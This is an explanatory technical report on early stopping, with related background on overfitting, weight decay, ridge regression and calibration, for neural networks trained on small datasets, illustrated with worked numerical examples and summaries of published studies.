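# Early stopping and dropout for neural networks trained on small datasets

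## Overfitting, and what it means for a dataset to be small

Early stopping and dropout are regularisers, meaning changes to how a neural network is trained that aim to reduce its error on new examples rather than on the training set. They address overfitting, in which the network fits chance patterns in its training examples, which raises its error on new ones. Overfitting is more likely when the dataset is small, because chance patterns that would average out in a large sample remain in a small one.

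### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input as a list of numbers (for example, the pixel values of an image) and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 5,050 weights, not counting the constant that each unit usually adds to its sum.

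Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far predictions fall from the correct answers. The squared difference between the two is a common choice, averaged over the training examples. The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent, for which Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, give an update equivalent to

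w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step usually uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. A run of 100 epochs uses every example 100 times, so the weights can end up fitting the quirks of particular examples.

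To find out whether this has happened, practitioners divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to update the weights. They withhold the validation set from those updates and use it to make choices, such as how many hidden units to have or when to stop. They use the test set only to measure the finished network, and Duarte and colleagues warn against ever using it to make decisions about the model. Using an error measurement to choose a network makes it a less reliable measure of that network. If someone trains twenty networks and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, part of its advantage is luck that will not carry over to new examples.

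Setting aside validation data hurts when the dataset is small. With 200 labelled examples, holding out 40 for validation removes a fifth of the data from training, and each misclassified validation example still adds 2.5 percentage points to the validation error rate.

### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training examples. Strictly, error on new examples is an average over everything the data source could produce, which nobody can compute, so the standard substitute for the gap is test error minus training error. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, caution against equating the two, since the substitute also reflects noise in the test set, repeated use of the same data, and any shift between the data at hand and the data the network will be used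 on later.

Real loss curves are seldom as clear as the ones textbooks usually use to illustrate overfitting, where training loss keeps falling over the epochs while validation loss falls, levels off and climbs. In *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) drew on their university teaching to argue that overfitting is a matter of degree, and that the literature offers no threshold for how large the gap between the two losses must be to count as overfitting. The mistakes they collected from students included the beliefs that a training loss of zero proves overfitting and that 10,000 data points rule it out.

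A large gap is a warning sign, but shrinking it is the wrong goal. The figures below are invented.

| Training method | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Method A | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Method B | 9% | 16% | 7 points |
| Method C | 23% | 26% | 3 points |

Method A cuts the gap by more than half, but only because the network does worse on the training examples. It does no better on new ones. Method C has the smallest gap but produces the worst network because it underfits, meaning that the network misses real structure in the data and makes errors on training and new examples alike. Only Method B achieves the purpose of a regulariser, which is to improve performance on new examples. The distinction matters when reading the experimental literature, because a report that some method "reduced overfitting" may be based on the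 last column alone.

Bandeira and colleagues list excessive regularisation and insufficient training among the causes of underfitting. Dropout can therefore cause underfitting if it regularises the network too strongly, and early stopping can if it ends training too soon.

### Bias, variance and weight decay

Statisticians describe the same trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size from the same source, training a network on each, and asking all the networks for a prediction on one particular input. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. For squared error the expected loss splits exactly:

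expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The last term is randomness in the answers themselves, which no method can remove. Underfitting shows up mainly as bias and overfitting mainly as variance. Variance tends to grow as the training set shrinks, since small samples differ more from one another. A regulariser typically reduces variance but adds some bias.

Weight decay is the plainest example. It adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, so that training minimises

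L(w) + λ Σ wᵢ²

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength. The penalty contributes 2λwᵢ to the gradient, so every step of gradient descent multiplies each weight by (1 − 2ηλ) before making the ordinary correction. Weights that the data do not keep pushing up decay towards zero, hence the name.

In linear regression, where the prediction is just a weighted sum of the inputs, this penalty gives ridge regression. Let X be the table of inputs with one row per example, y the list of correct answers, and I the identity matrix. If the squared errors are summed rather than averaged, the best weights have an exact formula:

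ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares, provided the inverse exists. Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares answer most in the directions where the data contain the least information. Along a direction in which the squared inputs sum to s², it multiplies the answer by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99% of its weight, and a direction with s² = 0.1 keeps about 9%.

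The right amount of regularisation depends on the data, as estimating a single unknown quantity shows. Suppose the true value is 1 and each reading of it has random error with variance 4. The plain average of n readings has no bias and a variance of 4/n. Ridge regression divides the sum of the readings by n + λ instead of n. With four readings and λ = 4, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25, for a total error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the plain average. With 100 readings, the same penalty reduces the error only from 0.04 to 0.0385. Raising λ to 100 with those 100 readings gives an error of 0.26, more than six times that of the plain average, so too much regularisation can be worse than none.

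Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that weight decay in linear networks suppresses components of the weights that are irrelevant to the problem and, at a well-chosen strength, some of the effect of noise in the answers. Recent work on much larger language models shows that the best strength depends on the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, with a fixed stock of text and no limit on computing, the best weight decay was 30 times the standard value. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay cut the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70% when text was repeated, but the same setting raised the loss when the model saw each text only once.

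### When a dataset is small

No single number of examples separates small datasets from large ones. *PMLBmini* (2024), a collection of test problems for data-scarce applications, includes only tables with at most 500 rows. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) worked with up to 10,000 rows in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. *Pre-training under infinite compute* treats 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) as scarce. In *Small Data Explainer*, Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues (2025) note that the field has no agreed definition and that the variety among examples matters as well as their number. In their example, six patients make a small dataset, while six genetically identical mice in a laboratory experiment may not. Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, call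 a dataset small when it has fewer examples than the task typically requires. This definition is loose, but four things largely determine how many examples a task requires.

The number of weights is the obvious one. Peng and colleagues repeat an old rule of thumb that asks for at least ten examples per weight. Modern practice is nowhere near it. The makers of *A public dataset of Ariel simulated observations* (2026), which simulates a space telescope's measurements of distant planets' atmospheres, had 1,453 examples for networks of 15 million weights, or roughly 10,000 weights per example. The rule would have demanded 150 million examples. (Peng and colleagues also cite a newer figure of about 20 tokens per weight for language models, but that figure concerns how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data, and has little to do with where overfitting begins.)

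A high ratio of weights to examples allows overfitting but doesn't make it certain. In the classical account, test error falls and then rises as a model grows. With large neural networks, test error often rises until the network can just fit every training example, then falls again as the network grows further, a pattern known as double descent. Duarte and colleagues suggest that gradient descent acts as a regulariser by favouring some of the many perfect fits over others. It is not guaranteed to favour good ones. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) illustrates both harmless exact fits and one whose predictions are wrong everywhere except on the training examples.

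A dataset can be small even for a model with no hidden units if the input dimension, the count of numbers describing each example, is large. Bandeira and colleagues give the example of choosing a drug dose from the activity of thousands of genes when the study has far fewer patients. With more inputs than examples, least squares has no single answer, and if no two patients' records conflict, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. If a useless gene has one chance in a thousand of closely tracking the right dose across the patients in the study, about five of 5,000 useless genes will do so by chance. Ridge regression at least restores a unique answer, since XᵀX + λI has an inverse for any positive λ.

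Wrong labels also increase the amount of correctly labelled data a network needs. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, after adding copies with random labels. With ten random labels per correct one, the networks needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images to reach 90% accuracy. With fifty, they needed about 10,000, alongside half a million randomly labelled ones. The networks did tolerate heavy noise, as the title says, but only with enough correct labels, and the 2,000 that were enough at the first noise level were too few at the second.

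Pretraining a network on a large body of other data gives it useful weights to start from, so it needs fewer examples when it is trained further on the target data, a step known as fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by estimating how much more Python code a network trained from scratch would need to match one pretrained on English text. For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it would need about 1,000 times as much. The advantage shrank as the amount of Python grew, and by the paper's fitted formula, ten times as much Python divides the multiplier by between six and seven. Pretraining made results worse for the smallest networks when Python was plentiful.

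Hollmann and colleagues took the idea further with TabPFN, a network pretrained on around 100 million synthetic tables. It reads the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights, so there is no training run to stop early. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and *TabPFN-3* (2026), from TabPFN's developer Prior Labs, has since reported leading results at up to a million rows. Ordinary fine-tuning does change a pretrained network's weights, and it can still overfit. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli's list of mistakes also includes the belief that a pretrained network cannot overfit.

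Early stopping halts training when error on the validation set stops falling, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest validation error. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them.

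## How early stopping works: patience and restoring the best weights

Early stopping requires deciding when to halt training and which weights to keep. The simplest version checks the validation loss every few epochs, halts as soon as the loss is higher than at the previous check, and restores the weights from that previous check. Real validation curves often fluctuate too much for this rule to work well. In *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, Prechelt (1998) recorded a validation curve for a small network trained on a dataset about glass. The curve went through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205, but the simple rule would have ended training at the first.

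The usual remedy is patience, the number of successive evaluations without improvement that the user allows before training halts.

### The algorithm step by step

The user chooses a patience and a maximum number of epochs, and a counter starts at zero. After each epoch, the training program does the following:

1. Evaluate the network on the validation set.
2. Compare the validation loss with the lowest one so far.
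3. If the new loss is lower, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that point) over the old one and set the counter back to zero.
4. If the new loss is equal or higher, add one to the counter.
5. Halt if the counter has reached the patience or the epochs have run out. Otherwise, train for another epoch.
6. After halting, restore the saved checkpoint.

The table follows these steps for an invented run.

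| Epoch | Validation loss | Lowest so far | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 3 |

With a patience of 2, training halts at epoch 5 and the program keeps the weights from epoch 3. The loss at epoch 5 is lower than at epoch 4, but it still counts as a failure because each loss is compared with the best so far. With a patience of 3, training continues past epoch 5, reaches a new lowest loss at epoch 6 and halts at epoch 9, and the program keeps the weights from epoch 6. Whenever the counter ends a run, the halting epoch is the kept epoch plus the patience. The program discards the weights from the epochs after the kept one, which serve only to check whether the loss would soon improve. The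 check covers only a few epochs, and some validation curves fall again much later.

Without step 6, the user is left with the weights from the halting epoch. With a patience of 2, the validation loss is then 0.49 instead of 0.48, which hardly matters. With a patience of 3, it is 0.54 instead of 0.47, about 15% higher. Training with a patience of 3 produces the better network but then continues past it, so without restoration the final result is worse than with a patience of 2. Raising the patience is therefore only safe if the program also restores the best weights.

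Many implementations add a tolerance, the smallest drop in loss that counts as an improvement. With a tolerance of 0.02, the drop from 0.48 to 0.47 would not count. A patience of 3 would then halt training at epoch 6 and restore epoch 3, even though epoch 6 had the lower loss. A suitable tolerance also depends on the units of the loss, since a drop of 0.02 may be large for one problem and trivial for another. In *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, Jensen and Koopman (2026) avoid this problem when predicting cloud cover by training for 50 iterations, measuring the validation loss, and setting the tolerance to one ten-thousandth of that value. Their patience is also 50 iterations, and they keep the weights with the lowest validation loss. In their simulations with this rule, the validation loss depended little on the size of the network, except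 that very narrow networks tended to do worse.

### What the software does by default

Libraries differ on these settings, and some defaults are poor choices. The *EarlyStopping* documentation for Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, gives a default patience of 0 and a default of not restoring the best weights. On the losses above, those settings would stop training at epoch 4 and leave the user with that epoch's weights. The Keras source code shows that a patience of 0 normally behaves like a patience of 1, because the program adds one to the counter before comparing it with the patience. If the user turns restoration on, Keras restores the best weights at the end of training even when the run doesn't stop early.

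The PyTorch Lightning library has a default patience of 3 and requires the user to name the score to monitor. Its early-stopping class keeps no copy of the weights, according to Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.pytorch.callbacks.early_stopping*, so the user has to save and reload the best checkpoint separately. Patience there counts validation checks instead of epochs. If the program checks only every tenth epoch, a patience of 3 means at least 40 epochs, because the first check sets a score and the next three must fail to beat it. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* describes patience the same way for a library that many people use to fine-tune language models, where evaluations can come after a set number of training steps. A patience of 3 may therefore allow far more training in one project than in another.

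Early stopping is off by default in *MLPClassifier*, the neural-network classifier in the scikit-learn library. When the user turns it on, the program sets aside 10% of the training data and stops training when accuracy on that data has not improved by at least 0.0001 for ten epochs. The scikit-learn documentation suggests the L-BFGS optimiser for small datasets because it can converge faster and perform better there, but the early stopping setting has no effect with that optimiser.

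### Prechelt's three families of criteria

Patience is one way to decide that validation error has stopped improving. Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria from three families. All of them keep the weights that had the lowest validation error during training, so they differ only in when they end training.

Let E_va(t) be the validation error after epoch t and E_opt(t) the lowest validation error up to that epoch. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest:

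GL(t) = 100 × (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

The criterion GL_α stops training after the first epoch where GL(t) exceeds α. In the invented run above, GL is about 4.2 at epoch 4 and 10.6 at epoch 7. So GL₂ would stop at epoch 4 and keep the weights from epoch 3, while GL₅ would stop at epoch 7 and keep the weights from epoch 6.

The second family, PQ, also takes account of how fast the training error is falling. Prechelt's reasoning was that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse itself while the network is still learning quickly. He divided training into strips of k epochs, with k = 5, and measured progress over a strip as

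P_k(t) = 1000 × (average training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1)

PQ_α stops training at the end of the first strip for which GL(t) / P_k(t) exceeds α. Suppose validation error is 5% above its lowest value, so GL(t) is 5. If training error fell from 0.30 to 0.26 in equal steps over the last strip, P₅ is about 77 and the quotient is 0.06, so training continues under PQ₁. If training error has nearly levelled off, at 0.202, 0.201, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.200, P₅ is 3 and the quotient is 1.7, so PQ₁ stops training.

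The third family, UP, does not depend on how much validation error rises. UP_s halts training when the error has risen in s successive strips, each compared with the strip before it. This resembles patience, except that patience compares each epoch with the best one so far. If each strip in the invented run were one epoch long, UP₂ would not halt at epoch 5, because the loss fell from epoch 4 to epoch 5. It would halt at epoch 8 and keep epoch 6, whereas a patience of 2 halts at epoch 5 and keeps epoch 3. None of the three families guarantees that training will end, so Prechelt also halted any run whose progress fell below 0.1 or that reached 3,000 epochs.

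He tested the criteria on 12 real problems, including medical diagnosis and credit-card approval, with between 214 and 7,200 examples each. He split each dataset at random in three different ways, each time using half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. He combined 12 layouts of hidden units, none with more than 32 units, with two types of output unit to make 24 architectures. For each of the 1,296 training runs, he recorded when each of the 14 criteria would have stopped it, so he could compare them all on the same runs.

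Criteria that stop training later produced somewhat better networks but took much longer. Switching from UP₂, the fastest, to PQ₃, one of the slowest, lowered average test error by 3.5% (from 1.024 to 0.988, on a scale where GL₂ scores 1) and took about four times as long. The fastest criteria matched the lowest validation error that any of the 14 found in about 60% of runs, and the slowest did so in about 80%. Much of the extra time did not improve the final network, since roughly a fifth of training time with UP₂ came after the epoch whose weights were kept, compared with about two thirds with PQ₃.

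In a companion chapter, *Early Stopping*, Prechelt recommended fast criteria unless a gain of that size was worth the time. For someone who trains several networks and keeps the best, he preferred GL because it offered the best chance of finding a good result for the time spent. For the best average result from a single run, he suggested PQ if the network overfits very little and UP otherwise.

The experiment is unusually relevant here because its datasets were small by today's standards, but its advice about training time is dated. A network with 32 hidden units now trains in seconds or minutes on a few thousand examples, so a fourfold increase in training time is often negligible. The 4% is an average over 12 problems, all using a single training algorithm, and individual runs varied widely.

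### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy holds

Prechelt's criteria all monitored the squared error that the networks were trained to reduce. In classification, the user often cares about a different measure, such as accuracy, the share of examples the network labels correctly. The training loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the highest probability, cross-entropy also depends on how confident the network was, and a confident mistake increases it greatly.

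Suppose a network sorts 100 validation examples into two classes and gets the same 75 right at epoch 10 and at epoch 20. At epoch 10 it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 every time. The cross-entropy loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.22 for each correct answer and 1.61 for each mistake, which averages 0.57. By epoch 20 it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.98. The loss falls to 0.02 for each correct answer but rises to 3.91 for each mistake, so the average validation loss increases by almost three quarters, to 0.99, even though every predicted label is the same.

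*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) shows nearly this pattern on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Validation loss was lowest between epochs 4 and 6 and then rose to 1.13, while accuracy fell only from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9. Training loss fell by more than 60% over those three epochs. The paper attributes the rise in validation loss to growing overconfidence and recommends stopping near the minimum loss. That was also a good choice for accuracy here, but this was a single run. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) had already reported the same effect in handwritten-digit classifiers, whose test loss rose through overconfidence while accuracy stayed the same.

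If rising confidence can account for a rising loss, the epoch with the lowest validation loss may not be the one at which the network is best at telling the classes apart. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, made this precise by splitting the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = calibration error + refinement error

A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. It reflects how well the network separates the classes. In the two-class example, assuming the network's 75% accuracy holds for both classes, the best correction is to replace every stated confidence with 0.75. Refinement error is therefore 0.56 at both epochs, while calibration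 error, the rest of the loss, grows from less than 0.01 to 0.43.

Suppose instead that the network had improved to 78 correct answers by epoch 20, still with a confidence of 0.98. Its raw loss would be 0.88, so early stopping on the loss would keep the weights from epoch 10. After the confidence is corrected, though, the loss would be 0.53 at epoch 20 and 0.56 at epoch 10. The later network is better, and its overconfidence is easy to fix after training.

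Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their minima at different epochs in practice, so the epoch with the lowest total loss is best for neither. They propose stopping when refinement error is lowest and fixing calibration afterwards. To estimate refinement error, they apply temperature scaling after every epoch. This method raises the predicted probabilities to a single power, chosen to minimise the validation loss, and then rescales them to add up to one. It makes the network more or less confident without changing which class it picks. They keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after this adjustment.

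Choosing the epoch this way instead of by raw validation loss improved the results of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. Test loss, measured after temperature scaling of the final network, fell from 0.161 to 0.154, and accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. Choosing by validation accuracy did about as well. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test loss fell from 1.015 to 0.983, but accuracy did not improve. The earlier paper *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) also compared raw scores with scores taken after adjustments such as temperature scaling, and its adjusted loss tended to favour later epochs. In one test on images with noisy labels, the chosen epoch moved from about epoch 10 to epoch 30.

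The case is much weaker for small datasets. Berta and colleagues also tested their method on 196 tabular datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and its advantage became clear only at around 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation. Below that, the results were too noisy to show which method was better. They acknowledge that their estimate is more prone to overfitting when the validation set is small.

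### Choosing afterwards, or halting along the way

A simpler idea is to monitor the score the user cares about. According to *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), its success depends on whether the score is used to stop training or only to choose a checkpoint. The paper compares patience with post-hoc checkpoint selection, in which the network trains for a fixed number of epochs and the user then picks the checkpoint with the best validation score. Post-hoc selection amounts to early stopping with a patience as long as the whole run, so the score doesn't affect how long training lasts.

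The researchers used 26 tabular datasets with 1,000 to about 45,000 examples each. On each dataset, they trained networks with one hidden layer for up to 20,000 epochs, varying the number of weights from 0.3 to 50 per training example. They also trained a much deeper network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet-200, which has 200 image classes. Patience was 20 epochs throughout. They trained every network to the end and then worked out where patience would have halted it, so both methods applied to the same run.

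There were three target scores. Besides accuracy, they used macro-F1, which measures how well the network finds each class without false alarms and then gives rare and common classes equal weight, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures agreement between predicted and true classes. For each choice of checkpoint they computed

gap = (best test score in the full run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score in the full run

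The results are 95th percentiles, so they describe bad cases rather than typical ones. A value of 0.171 means that one run in twenty lost more than 17.1% of the best score available. Some gap is unavoidable, because the best test score among thousands of epochs is partly due to luck. The table gives the results for tabular data and networks trained with cross-entropy. C-Loss is an alternative loss that limits how much any one mistake can add to the total.

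| Target score | Score monitored | Gap, post-hoc selection | Gap, patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Accuracy | C-Loss | 0.193 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| Macro-F1 | C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| MCC | Cross-entropy | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| MCC | C-Loss | 0.129 | 0.279 |
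| MCC | MCC | 0.107 | 0.324 |

Monitoring the target score itself gave the smallest gap for all three targets with post-hoc selection, but the largest with patience. For macro-F1, the gap grew from 0.171 to 0.434, while the gap from monitoring cross-entropy grew only from 0.312 to 0.335. This is probably because accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC change only when a prediction switches class, so they can stay flat for many epochs and use up the patience while the loss is still falling slowly. A patience of 20 epochs is also very short for a run of 20,000.

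The image results were different. For networks trained with cross-entropy, monitoring cross-entropy was a poor choice under either method, with a gap of 0.183 for accuracy. Monitoring C-Loss gave a gap of 0.016, and monitoring accuracy gave 0.018 post hoc and 0.030 with patience. This fits the account of overconfidence above, because a few very confident mistakes can dominate cross-entropy but not C-Loss. The worst failure came from networks trained with C-Loss when macro-F1 was both the target and the monitored score. The gap was 0.037 post hoc but 0.972 with patience, so in the worst runs patience stopped training when the network had learned almost nothing.

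No single score was best everywhere, and neither the number of weights per example nor how easily the classes separate predicted how large the gap would be. Apicella and colleagues tried only one value of patience and left out datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, partly because validation scores are less reliable on small validation sets, so their results can't be used to decide what to do with a few hundred examples. Their results match Prechelt's in that stopping later tends to find better weights, and they suggest that stopping too soon can worsen results by far more in bad cases than his average of 4%.

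When a full run takes little compute, as it usually does with a small dataset and network, it is safer to train for the whole budget and then choose the checkpoint by the score that matters. If training must stop early, the results on tabular data support monitoring the training loss when the target score is macro-F1 or MCC. A program could also use the loss to decide when to stop and macro-F1 to decide which checkpoint to save, but Apicella and colleagues left tests of such combinations to future work.

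## Why stopping early restrains a network

Keeping an earlier checkpoint can help only if the network was better partway through training than at the end. The usual explanation for this is that gradient descent fits some patterns in the training data much sooner than others, and that the early patterns contain more signal (relationships that also hold for new examples) and less noise than the late ones. If both claims are true, stopping at the right moment leaves out mostly noise.

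In linear regression, a short calculation shows when the premises hold. It also shows that early stopping has nearly the same effect as ridge regression, with training time taking the place of the penalty.

### Strong and weak directions

The loss here is half the average squared error, and every weight starts at zero. The space of weights has a set of perpendicular directions along which training proceeds independently. These are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, where n is the number of examples. Along each direction the loss is a parabola, and its curvature s is the average squared size of the inputs in that direction. In a table of house sales, for example, floor area and number of rooms usually rise together, so the direction for overall size has a high curvature and the direction for having many rooms in a small area has a low one.

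Let c be the weight that best fits the training data along one direction, and w(t) the weight after t steps. The gradient is s(w(t) − c), so a step with learning rate η gives

w(t+1) = w(t) + ηs(c − w(t))

Each step closes a fraction ηs of the remaining distance to c. As long as ηs is less than 1, the fraction of the way to the full fit that gradient descent has covered after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηs)^t

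Ridge regression with penalty λ covers a fraction

s / (s + λ)

This is the shrinkage formula from the start of the report, with averages over the examples in place of sums. When s is small, gradient descent covers roughly ηts and ridge covers roughly s/λ, so the two agree if λ = 1/(ηt). The table uses this relation with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature s | Gradient descent, 50 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.2 | Gradient descent, 500 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.02 |
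|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.636 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.394 | 0.333 |

Gradient descent takes 44 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the solution along the strongest direction, where s is 1, and about 4,600 steps along the weakest, where s is 0.01. After 50 steps, it has almost finished fitting the strongest direction and barely started on the weakest. The stopping time therefore determines which directions the model can use, and training for twice as long has a similar effect to halving the ridge penalty.

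The two methods differ most in the strong directions. Ridge holds the weight at 83% of its full fit when s is 1, while gradient descent lets it reach 99.5%. Lowering λ to 0.005 would bring ridge to 99.5% as well, but ridge would then cover 67% of the weakest direction instead of 5%. Early stopping separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply than any single ridge penalty can. (Dropout has its own link to ridge, which a later section explains.)

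### What halting leaves out

So far the calculation supports only the premise about order. Whether halting helps depends on what the slow directions contain. Suppose the true weight along a direction is β, the noise in the answers has variance σ², and training has covered a fraction g of the way to the full fit. That direction then adds, on average,

sβ²(1 − g)² + (σ²/n)g²

to the squared error of the predictions, measured at the training inputs against the true values. The first term is signal that the model has yet to learn, and the second is noise that it has already fitted. A full fit (g = 1) takes in the same amount of noise, σ²/n, from every direction. The signal, sβ², is smaller where the curvature is low, unless the true weights there are large enough to make up for it.

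In an invented case, 100 training examples have noise of variance 1. One direction has s = 1, fifty have s = 0.01, and the true weight is 0.3 in all of them. Each direction adds 0.01 to the error of the full fit, for a total of 0.51. Stopping after 50 steps reduces the total to 0.052, and ridge with λ = 0.2 reduces it to 0.051. Nearly all of the gain comes from barely fitting the fifty weak directions, because ignoring the signal in one adds only 0.0009 to the error, while fitting it fully adds 0.01. Stopping early hardly changes the error from noise in the strong direction, which falls only from 0.01 to 0.0099.

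With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the full fit has an error of only 0.0051, and stopping after 50 steps raises it to 0.041. More data makes the weak directions worth learning, so the best stopping time is later. Early stopping therefore helps more when data are scarce.

Stopping early can also be a mistake with little data. If the true weights in the fifty weak directions were 3 instead of 0.3, the full fit on 100 examples would still have an error of 0.51, but stopping after 50 steps would raise the error to 4.08. Gradient descent would still learn the weak directions last, but they would hold most of the signal.

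### How close early stopping comes to ridge

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) proved that early stopping is never much worse than ridge regression with the matching penalty. They studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Starting from zero, gradient flow covers a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance to the least-squares solution by time t, along a direction where the loss has curvature s. At any stopping time t, the expected squared error of its weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with penalty λ = 1/t.

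The proof compares the fractions of the distance that gradient flow and ridge cover in each direction. With x = ts, gradient flow leaves exp(−x) of the distance uncovered and ridge leaves 1/(1 + x), which is never smaller, so gradient flow never misses more signal than ridge. It can fit more noise, because it covers up to 1.2985 times as much of the distance, with the largest ratio near x = 1.8. The noise term scales with the square of the fraction covered, so gradient flow's noise term is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's.

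The theorem assumes that the weights start at zero and that the answers are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The noise must average zero, have the same variance for every example and be uncorrelated between examples. The theorem makes no assumptions about the inputs, which may outnumber the examples. The bound also covers predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over true weights with no preferred direction, and they did not know whether it holds for every particular set of true weights. On the same average, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 when each method uses its best setting. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, it was 1.004. These results do not guarantee a low error, because a badly chosen stopping time can raise the error as much as a badly chosen penalty can.

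*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) removes the averaging over directions but requires stronger conditions on the inputs and a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio. It compares excess error, the amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error. For any ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess error within a constant factor of ridge's, though the constant can be larger than 1.69. The reverse does not hold, because even with its best penalty, ridge can have a larger excess error than gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples.

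The table above suggests that this is because ridge can't keep noise out of the weak directions without also holding back part of the strong ones, which hurts accuracy when nearly all the signal is in the strong directions. In one such case covered by the paper's formulas, 100 times as much data divides gradient descent's worst-case error by about 60 and ridge's by at most about 40.

The paper also describes a problem on which gradient descent does badly even with the best stopping time. One direction holds all the signal, and there are at least n² other, very weak directions that together absorb part of the signal in the training answers. The error of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2), so ten times as much data might remove only 37% of it. The error of stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once falls almost as fast as 1/n. Limiting how often training reuses an example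 can therefore work when stopping ordinary gradient descent early doesn't.

Results that hold only up to a constant factor can't settle which method is better on a given dataset. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied a model of classification with some random labels. They proved that ridge with the best penalty beats gradient flow with the best stopping time whenever stopping early helps at all, though the margin is small. The true rule in their model has no preferred direction, and Ali and colleagues found that in this case the best ridge penalty is never worse on average than the best stopping time.

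### Classification, where the weights never settle

With least squares, gradient descent approaches a best fit and then stays near it, but cross-entropy often has no best fit. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy, turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If there are more inputs than training examples, some choice of weights usually classifies every training example correctly, and making those weights larger always lowers the training loss. Doubling them can raise a predicted probability from 88% to 98%. The weights can grow without limit, producing the same overconfidence that can make validation loss rise while accuracy stays the same.

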